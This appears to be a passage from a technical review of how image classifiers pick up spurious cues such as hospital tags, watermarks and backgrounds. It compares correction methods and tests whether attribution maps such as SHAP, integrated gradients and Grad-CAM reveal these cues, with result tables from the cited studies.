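The search led to water, waves and marine animals for ResNet-50's "snorkel" class, and to scenes of people typing, with or without a visible key, for a vision transformer's "space bar" class. Singla and Feizi's workers had also found only spurious units for "space bar", in a different network and with a different method.

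On Waterbirds, the search started from "a picture of a bird" and used a vision-language model to describe successful images. It found "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used such descriptions to guess the background of each training image and retrained a classifier with group DRO, a step that needs training data even though the search does not. The retrained classifier's worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for group DRO with the true background labels.

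A drawing of waves that gets the label "snorkel" doesn't show what the classifier uses when a snorkel is in view. Carnemolla and colleagues score their descriptions by how closely they match the class name, but note that a poor match may reflect a real bias in the classifier. A low score could therefore mean either that the search failed or that it found a spurious cue. The search also fails on cues that are hard to put into words. It did not converge for "howler monkey", whose photographs often have fine patterns of foliage in the background.

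### A test of finding and fixing cues

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and five correction methods with very little data, as is common in medicine. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions. Each of these versions had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The rarest combinations of label and cue had only eight training images and two validation images.

One task was to find breast cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In the version where colour matched the label in 98% of images, an ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images, but 55.3% of the images in a test set where colour and label were unrelated.

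SpRAy had to work out which images contained the cue. Its labels were nearly perfect for an artificial dataset where the cue was background brightness. For four of the nine dataset versions, including both that linked blond hair with gender, the researchers got no usable labels. In one set of faces with a watermark that varied in strength, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. For some tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to occur in one class, which was a real pattern but not the one the researchers were looking for.

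Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the groups by hand on plots of the maps. They knew what the cue was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects a model by retraining its final layer on a small balanced set, while group DRO retrains the whole network. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue and removes it, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. All four methods require knowing which images contain the cue.

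Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes the counterexamples that a dataset lacks. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed as well. If the network's answer changes to "cancer" after an edit that altered only the slide's colour, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. Bender, who helped devise CFKD, and colleagues had earlier reported that it works even when the cue and label always occur together.

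The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue. Methods that need cue labels received the correct ones. "One rare group" marks a version in which the colour varied freely in one class.

| Task and spurious cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
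| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer (slide colour) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer (slide colour, one rare group) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine versions. Its one clear failure was on the slides with one rare group, where the average did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because they could not judge whether the edited tissue was realistic. Only group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average in every version.

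The conditions favoured CFKD in one respect. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so it gave CFKD information that eight images per group couldn't provide. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the network being corrected had already learned to classify. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

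Results were usually worse with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles, below the uncorrected network. On the smiling faces it fell from 68.7% to 57.0% because the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to pick the wrong setting. Another setting in the same search would have done almost as well as RR-ClArC did with correct labels.

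### Cues without a location

A scanner can change the brightness or contrast of a whole image, and a patient's sex may affect the entire chest X-ray. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such cues from those with a clear position, such as a ruler or a band-aid next to a mole. A patch cannot cover a colour shift, and a heatmap that is bright over the lungs looks the same whether the network uses the disease or the contrast. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race. Covering a cue that has a clear position can also mislead, because a band-aid may overlap the mole.

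Pahde and colleagues search for these cues in the network's activations a(x). They compute a direction h from a few images known to have the cue and others without it, then use the score h · a(x) to rank all the other images by how strongly each seems to show the cue. A person checks the top-ranked images and corrects the labels, and the program recomputes h. The method can find every image from a certain scanner without locating the cue in the pixels, but it needs some examples to start with, and finding the direction doesn't show that the network's answer depends on it.

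Confirming this requires an intervention. For colour or contrast, an experimenter can adjust a slide from one hospital to look like the other's and see whether the diagnosis changes. A patient's sex is much harder to edit, so researchers often vary the training data instead, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the cue and label were linked in training. Their tests included detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue. They got the best results by both balancing the data and training the network to keep disease and cue information in separate parts of its last layer.

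An engineer with a finished network can't vary its training data. If she also can't edit the cue in the images, the best available check is a matched test set like the one for hip fractures. Matching requires a record of the scanner, the patient's sex and anything else that might matter, and it can't rule out that the network relies on a variable nobody recorded.

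## Attribution maps tested on models with a known spurious cue

Searches for unknown cues often start from an attribution map, which is assumed to be bright over the evidence the network used. This assumption is hard to check on an ordinary network because nobody knows what evidence it uses. Researchers therefore build networks with a known fault by planting a cue in the training images. They confirm that adding the cue to other images changes the network's answers, then look at the maps.

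### Making sure that the network uses the cue

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a network that classifies X-rays for cancer. The network may ignore a watermark that matches the label perfectly if the medical features already allow high accuracy. The paper therefore reassigns labels so that the medical features predict them less well, then adds watermarks that match the new labels. If the medical features now allow at most 60% accuracy, for example, a network that is right 95% of the time must be using the watermark.

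A network may also rely on the absence of a cue. If the watermark is at the top edge in one class and at the bottom edge in the other, a network could distinguish the classes using only the bottom edge, where a missing watermark indicates the first class. A fair test therefore has to accept a map that highlights either edge.

Adebayo and colleagues do not change the labels. They test afterwards whether a model relies on the cue by adding it to other images, using the earlier cut-offs of 85% and 10%. The normal networks serve as controls and stay below 10% for every class and cue.

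### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and others trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from birds in images whose backgrounds matched the label, and the attribution maps highlighted the background. The 2022 study examined whether maps would also help someone who doesn't know what the cue is.

For this study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and name dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each cue was paired with a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

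They computed maps with input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image (50 here). Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back through the network and sets negative values to zero along the way.

The maps were compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. In the table, Eᵣ is the map from a reliant network, Eₙ is the map from a normal one, x⁺ is an image with the cue, and x⁻ is an image without it. G is an ideal map that highlights only the cue.

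| Measure | Maps compared | Score of a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Eᵣ(x⁺) and G | High |
| Cue absent | Eᵣ(x⁻) and Eₙ(x⁻) | Low |
| False alarm | Eₙ(x⁺) and Eᵣ(x⁺) | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Eₙ(x⁺) and G | Low |

The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled the ideal map, for reliant and normal networks.

| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, normal | Knees, reliant | Knees, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
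|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation scored highest for reliant networks, but also for normal networks, whose answers hardly depend on the tag. To detect a fault, a method has to score the two kinds of network differently. The largest difference was 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands. On dogs the difference was close to zero, and the gradient maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map slightly more than those of reliant networks did. Comparing the two networks' maps directly gave false-alarm scores of 0.45 to 0.73.

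All four methods did badly on background blur, with known-cue scores of 0.13 to 0.35. A correct map would be bright across a large area with few sharp edges. However, an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how badly the methods failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which measures how a class score changes along a direction in the network's activations that represents a named concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, though not on the blur, and seemed less prone to false alarms than the maps. But detecting reliance on the tag required testing the concept "tag". When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the results did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a spurious cue and normal networks.

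### Maps of images without the cue

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her, citing the cue-absent scores. For the tag, these were 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation.

On the paper's scale, SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity. So for three of the four methods, the maps of reliant and normal networks looked quite different even without a tag in the picture, which is a good result under the paper's measure, and only the guided backpropagation result fits the paper's conclusion.

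A low score doesn't prove that the maps are useful, either, because two normal networks with different random seeds might also produce dissimilar maps. The paper gives no baseline for that comparison. The engineer has only one network, so she has nothing to compare its maps with. The study's user experiment is better evidence about what people notice.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a classifier instead of a person to predict from an attribution map whether a network relied on a spurious cue. They added a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture to simple pictures of shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy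 on maps from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would score 0.5.

The name comes from information theory. The best possible second classifier would have an average loss of 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of maps. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

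For integrated gradients, the scores on dSprites were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On 3dshapes they were at least 0.98 for all three cues. The scores were just as high on 3dshapes images that had no cue and did not belong to the cue's class, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the fault in those maps. They conclude that maps often hold imperceptible information about a spurious cue.

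This information would be hard to use in practice, because the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was already known, and half of them relied on it. The result may also reflect differences between the networks other than reliance on the cue. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal maps, which highlight the cue or the shape according to what the network would use. On dSprites images with neither the cue nor its class, the two groups' ideal maps are alike, and the second classifier scored 0.49. Real maps that differ on such images must differ for some other reason, perhaps a side effect of training on different pictures.

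Cardozo and colleagues also applied the SSIM measures to maps of pure noise. The noise maps scored 0.965 for the known cue and 0.996 on the other two measures, close to the scores of ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two images of random noise score below 0.001. SSIM depends on the range of pixel values the user sets, which may explain the difference. A scale of "weak" and "high" similarity from one study can't safely be applied to another, so each study needs its own random maps for comparison.

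### Three artefacts on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, got better results from some methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not tested. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three artefacts to the images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted cover over the lower part of the image. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with the disease and in none of the others, in both training and testing. The networks' AUC rose with this percentage, reaching almost 1.

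They applied five explanation methods to a ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP hide regions of the image, and Gifsplanation generates an altered X-ray that would get the opposite diagnosis. They also tested Attri-Net, a separate network that generates a map for each disease and computes its diagnosis from those maps with a simple formula, so the maps are part of the calculation rather than a later approximation of it.

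Their main measure is confounder sensitivity,

CS = |C ∩ T| / |C|,

where C is the set of pixels that the artefact changed and T is the 10% of pixels with the highest importance. They also measured the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the artefact. This should be low if the artefact changed the diagnosis. Both measures used at most 100 images, all of them cases where the artefact did change it.

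SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the tag's small size, since a single SHAP region is more likely to cover a tag completely. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results, and in the example maps it was the only method that showed the lines clearly. Guided backpropagation had about the same sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the artefact.

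SHAP had an advantage in this test because the researchers had selected images where removing the artefact changed the model's answer, and SHAP uses a similar criterion to score regions. If one of SHAP's regions covers the artefact, SHAP is nearly certain to mark that region as important.

Sun and colleagues scored only images on which adding the artefact changed the diagnosis, which also weakens the comparison with networks trained without artefacts. They expected a good method to have a sensitivity of zero for these networks, but even these networks reacted to the artefact on the scored images, so a map that highlighted it would have been correct. The result for guided backpropagation therefore isn't clear evidence of false alarms on its own, though it agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding.

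### Watermarks on dogs and cats

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed their experiment around false alarms. They trained 25 convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under each of three conditions, using 9,600 photographs split into training, validation and test sets. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third condition had no watermarks. They tested every network on images from all three conditions, and the table shows the average AUC.

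| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the class, so they had learned to use it.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Gradient SHAP (which approximates SHAP values from gradients), and deconvolution (which is closely related to guided backpropagation). For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels.

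They considered four reasons why this ratio might be high. The watermark might be linked to the class, the network might have learned to subtract it from the picture, it might be new to the network, or it might stand out. If the link to the class were the main reason, the ratio should be much higher for confounded networks than for the others.

In all three conditions, the ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without one. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced condition explained only 2% to 3%. The networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratios.

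The maps looked much like the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. The filter involves no network, yet it also gave the watermark high values. Clark and colleagues conclude that a map depends mostly on what stands out in the test image and very little on what the network learned.

They then reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The images contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, in all three conditions. Integrated gradients did the same for confounded and balanced networks. A user of these maps would probably have overlooked the watermark even when the network relied on it.

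The formula for integrated gradients may explain this, because it includes each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a bright watermark gets large values under the usual code and values near zero under the reversed one, regardless of how the network uses it. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant highlighted the watermark under both codes.

In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues used brightness as a cue that has no location in the image. They darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this set had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. All the attribution methods except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Deconvolution gave lightness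 extra importance only in networks trained with the brightness cue, and did so for both darkened and brightened images, as a correct method should.

The high ratios for networks trained without watermarks may not be entirely false alarms. These networks' AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. The watermark evidently affected their answers, and may have pushed them towards "cat", although results varied by about 0.03 between runs. A map that highlights the watermark would therefore be partly correct about the network. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each importance value, so their measure couldn't distinguish a watermark that counted for "dog" from one that counted against it. They tested one kind of convolutional network for each task and used the methods' default settings.

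Attribution maps don't always highlight a conspicuous cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, describes a small experiment on CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and cars. One network's training set had a 5 by 5 white square in the top left corner of every car picture. Its accuracy was 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. A control network trained without the square scored 83.5% on images with the square and 86.5% on images without it.

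On images with the square, the brightest point of the faulty network's map fell inside the square 96% of the time with input gradients and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. The brightest point of the control network's map never fell there. Clark and colleagues' result could still hold here, because a small square can get above-average importance without containing the brightest point of the map. Their watermark was also full of edges and covered about 12% of the image, compared with 2.4% for the square.

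When Birchfield removed the square from the test images, the faulty network's Grad-CAM maps still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time. Birchfield treats this as a sign that the network is fixed on that location. The maps may also be correct explanations, since an empty corner is evidence for "cat" if every car in training had a square. Such a map might well make an engineer suspicious, so attribution maps can sometimes reveal a cue even in images that don't contain it.

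### Suppressors and other limits of the formulas

A map can also highlight a feature that carries no information about the label but still helps the network. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor if it improves a prediction only by removing a disturbance from another feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a two-feature example that is easy to adapt to the knee radiograph.

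Let z be 1 for a knee with arthritis and −1 for a healthy one, and let η be the exposure of the radiograph, which varies from patient to patient and has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose the brightness at the joint is x₁ = z + η and the brightness of an empty corner is x₂ = η. The network can recover the diagnosis exactly by computing

f = x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z.

The model gives the corner as much weight as the joint, although the corner alone predicts nothing. A gradient map therefore highlights both equally, and an engineer who sees a bright corner may wrongly suspect a shortcut.

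Changing the exposure of the whole radiograph shifts x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves f unchanged. The network is therefore counterfactually invariant to exposure, although it relies on the brightness of the corner. If someone pasted a white tag there, x₂ would rise and the diagnosis could change, even though no training image had a tag. A changed diagnosis after pasting can therefore reveal a real weakness without proving that the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of disease.

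Wilming and colleagues also treat the case where the disturbances in the two features are only partly the same. If they have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂,

where α scales the weights to a fixed total length. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the feature that holds the evidence.

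*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists input gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions without being statistically associated with the label. Deletion tests reward maps that highlight suppressors, because removing one makes predictions worse. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could be suppressors. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That would suit someone screening for spurious cues, but it would hide suppressors from an engineer who wants to know which edits could mislead the network.

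For linear models, one method meets this requirement by scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. This covariance is zero for the corner because exposure is unrelated to the diagnosis.

It is uncertain how often suppressors distort maps in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods highlight them, but notes that the size of the effect is hard to estimate and may vary between applications. In Clark and colleagues' balanced condition, the networks could have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it. But their maps gave the watermark less importance than the maps of networks trained without watermarks did, so suppression was probably not the main reason the watermark was given importance.

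*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of models, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can't reliably reveal whether the output is sensitive to a watermark's pixels. The result covers methods whose values add up to the image's score minus the baseline's. For example, a network might give an image the same score with a black watermark as with a white one, but a higher score with a grey one. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the white watermark a total of zero, because the rise and fall in the score between black and white cancel, even though turning the watermark grey would change the score. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but trained networks may seldom behave like this.

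### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking a finished network, whereas Clark and colleagues doubt that the methods they tested can reveal shortcuts. The two studies used different versions of SHAP. The version Sun and colleagues used, which did well on chest X-rays, hides regions of the image, which is close to a direct test of reliance. Clark and colleagues used Gradient SHAP, which doesn't hide regions and is sensitive to pixel brightness. They tested no method that hides regions, so their results don't establish that such a method would give as many false alarms. It would, however, be open to missingness bias from the values used to fill the hidden regions.

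The results also depend on how success is measured. The brightest point of a map can fall on a cue while most of the cue's pixels are outside the top 10%, as may easily happen with long thin lines. Such a map would succeed by Birchfield's measure but largely fail by Sun and colleagues'. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM looked excellent on the white square and poor on the X-rays.

A cue's visibility affects both detection and false alarms. Tags, white squares and watermarks have sharp edges or strong contrast, and several attribution methods tend to highlight such features whether or not the network uses them. A test that plants a conspicuous cue and examines only networks that rely on it will therefore make these methods look better than they are. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment on dogs, the known-cue scores of 0.71 to 0.88 would look like a success on their own, but the scores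 from normal networks were almost identical.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew where the cue was, and most of their measures require that knowledge. Someone who doesn't already suspect the tag has to pick it out from everything else the map highlights. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tries to make this easier by summarising the importance of named parts of the picture across many images, and reports that the tables reveal shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contain them. But the method can only report on regions that its segmentation separates. Adebayo and colleagues found that automatic segmentation isolated their hospital tag in 25% of the examples they tried, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

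A normal network for comparison is the best protection against false alarms, but an engineer who receives a finished network seldom has one. She can still compare the network's maps with the output of an edge filter and, if a map highlights a tag, test whether the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues call for earlier successes to be re-examined, including the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, though that finding rests on edits to the pictures as well as on the maps. The engineer can likewise remove or paste in a hospital tag, but if the network relies on a blurred background that the map doesn't highlight, she won't know to test for it.

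## Whether expert-like attribution maps go with better generalisation

An engineer who has no particular cue in mind may still use an attribution map to judge whether a network will generalise. She may expect the network to work at another hospital if its map of a knee radiograph is bright over the joint, where a radiologist would look, and reject it if the map is bright elsewhere. The thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) supported this inference, calling explanations "reliable indicators of generalizability". In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from the same assumption but came to doubt it.

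They reasoned that if good maps and good generalisation go together, training that improves one should improve the other. So they trained networks to ignore everything outside a region that matters for the diagnosis, then measured accuracy on a shifted test set and how closely the maps matched that region.

### Training a network to ignore the rest of the image

Each training image comes with a mask that marks the relevant region. "Right for the right reasons" (RRR), a method from 2017, penalises input gradients outside the mask. If p₀ and p₁ are the network's probabilities for two classes, the penalty is

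λ Σ (∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the pixels outside the mask and λ sets the penalty's weight. GradMask works similarly, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Both methods directly darken the gradient map outside the mask.

Viviano and colleagues added a method called activation difference (ActDiff), which doesn't involve maps. A program makes a copy x̃ of each image x and randomly shuffles the pixels outside the mask. Training then minimises

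L + λ‖o(x̃) − o(x)‖₂,

where L is the ordinary classification loss and o(x) is the list of numbers that a late layer computes from the image. The penalty is zero if shuffling the surroundings leaves this list unchanged. In an adversarial variant, a second network tries to tell from the list whether the image was shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this. The simplest method trains only on shuffled copies and tests on normal images.

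They scored input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps by their overlap with the mask. For each map, they kept as many of the brightest pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area those pixels share with the mask by the total area the two cover.

### Counting crosses

In an artificial task, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. Every training image also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The validation and test images had the box in the opposite corner. An ordinary ResNet-18 learned to use the position of the box and had an AUC of 0 on the reversed images, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order.

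Networks trained with ActDiff or the adversarial variant learned to count crosses. RRR and GradMask kept networks from using the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best accuracy. All four methods moved the attribution maps away from the box, and runs with higher overlap between the map and the crosses tended to have a higher AUC.

Networks trained only on shuffled copies also generalised, but their maps still marked the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside a mask can respond to similar shapes outside it. This may be harmless because ResNet-18 averages over all positions before its last layer, so a box in either corner may add about the same amount to the score. Since every image has a box, the ranking would then stay the same. The map would correctly show that the box affects the score, but an engineer who took it as a sign of poor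 generalisation would be wrong.

### Enlarged hearts and pneumonia

The medical tasks had a similar reversal. One was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two public collections, the NIH's and PadChest. Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from PadChest in the training set and 90% came from the NIH in the test set. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas as masks. Here the spurious cue was whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back.

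The table shows averages over ten runs, with overlap measured on integrated gradients. In the last row, the hospital or view was unrelated to the disease.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
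| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, cue unrelated to disease | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

ActDiff produced the largest gain on either task, from 0.20 to 0.68 on pneumonia, while its overlap fell under all three attribution methods. (One sentence in the paper reports a slight rise instead.) On the heart task, training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC of the linked conditions, with much less overlap than ActDiff or GradMask.

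Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between overlap and AUC across their runs on the medical tasks. The averages in the first six rows give a correlation of about 0.5 for hearts and −0.1 for pneumonia, but six points are too few to distinguish either from zero.

The last row partly supports the common inference. Ordinary networks trained without the spurious link had a much higher AUC than those trained with it, and a higher overlap under all three attribution methods. But an engineer with a single network can't make this comparison, and the overlap score depends on the mask's size. A random map would score about 0.33 if the mask covered half the image and about 0.03 if it covered 5%.

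It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. In a further search over settings, ActDiff reached 0.71 on pneumonia with the penalty weight λ at about 10⁻¹², which is practically zero. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. Some other difference between the training runs seems more likely to be the cause, and if so, there is little reason to expect better maps.

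The main experiments used a validation set with the reversed link to choose λ. In a separate experiment, λ was fixed at 1 and the validation images had the same link as the training images, as they would for someone with only one hospital's archive. On hearts, the ordinary network had a test AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for ActDiff, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for training on shuffled copies. On pneumonia, the ordinary network scored 0.37 and the other methods between 0.33 and 0.43.

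### Why a good map can accompany a bad model

A mask can exclude only cues that lie outside it. When Viviano and colleagues made the X-ray view correlate with pneumonia and compared the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients, the lungs, shoulders and torso all differed. A network could therefore detect the view from the lungs alone, and its attribution map would still look right.

A gradient penalty can also remove a spurious feature from the map while the network still relies on it. Suppose the network's score includes the term 3t² − 2t³, where t is the brightness of a hospital tag, with 0 for no tag and 1 for a tag. The term's gradient, 6t − 6t², is zero at both values. RRR would add no penalty and a gradient map would be dark over the tag, yet adding the tag would raise the score by 1.

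In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions. Forcing the gradient with respect to a feature to zero at the training points makes the function insensitive to that feature everywhere only if the function is very smooth. They recommend changing the irrelevant pixels during training and requiring the model's answer to stay correct.

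One experiment compared a gradient penalty with training on changed pixels, using images that showed a handwritten digit next to a decoy that revealed the label in training. The median gradient over the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with changed pixels. But the penalty had also shrunk the gradient over the digit. Relative to the digit's gradient, the decoy's was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with changed pixels. Worst-group accuracy was almost the same, at 46.2% with the penalty and 47.6% with changed pixels, so neither the absolute nor the relative gradient predicted which network would do better. Combining the two methods raised worst-group accuracy to 95.0%.

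Overlap is also a poor measure of whether a map is correct. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.20 to 0.30 between attribution maps and object outlines, with similar scores for all methods, because influential regions need not fill the object. If a network uses only a quarter of the masked region, a correct map scores 0.14 when the scoring rule selects as many pixels as the mask contains and the rest fall outside it. An expert may also leave out valid evidence, such as a healthy lung that is useful for comparison with the diseased one.

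Noise in the attribution maps also makes a relation with generalisation harder to find. Viviano and colleagues removed a pooling layer from ResNet-18 because it made the maps too noisy to use, and they still had to blur the gradient maps. They caution that they tested small medical datasets with large shifts, so a relation might exist in other settings.

### Later studies of training with masks

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks to keep their attributions inside boxes around objects. On two collections of everyday photographs, improving the placement of the attributions generally lowered accuracy somewhat, although some networks improved on both. The researchers point out that the test photographs contain the same spurious cues as the training photographs.

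The result was better on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background always matched in training. With boxes for only 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8% when the task was to name the background and the attributions had to stay outside the box. In this dataset, as with the crosses, a box excludes most of the spurious cue.

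Other studies report that maps and generalisation improved together. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) penalised differences between the networks' maps and the regions people considered important. The networks became better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of fake iris and computer-generated face, and their maps on test images looked more like people's. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) used masks learned by a program instead of masks from experts. When trained on one image collection and tested on another, its method reached 96.63% accuracy, compared with 91.92% for the best alternative. The paper attributes this improvement to the alignment between maps and masks.

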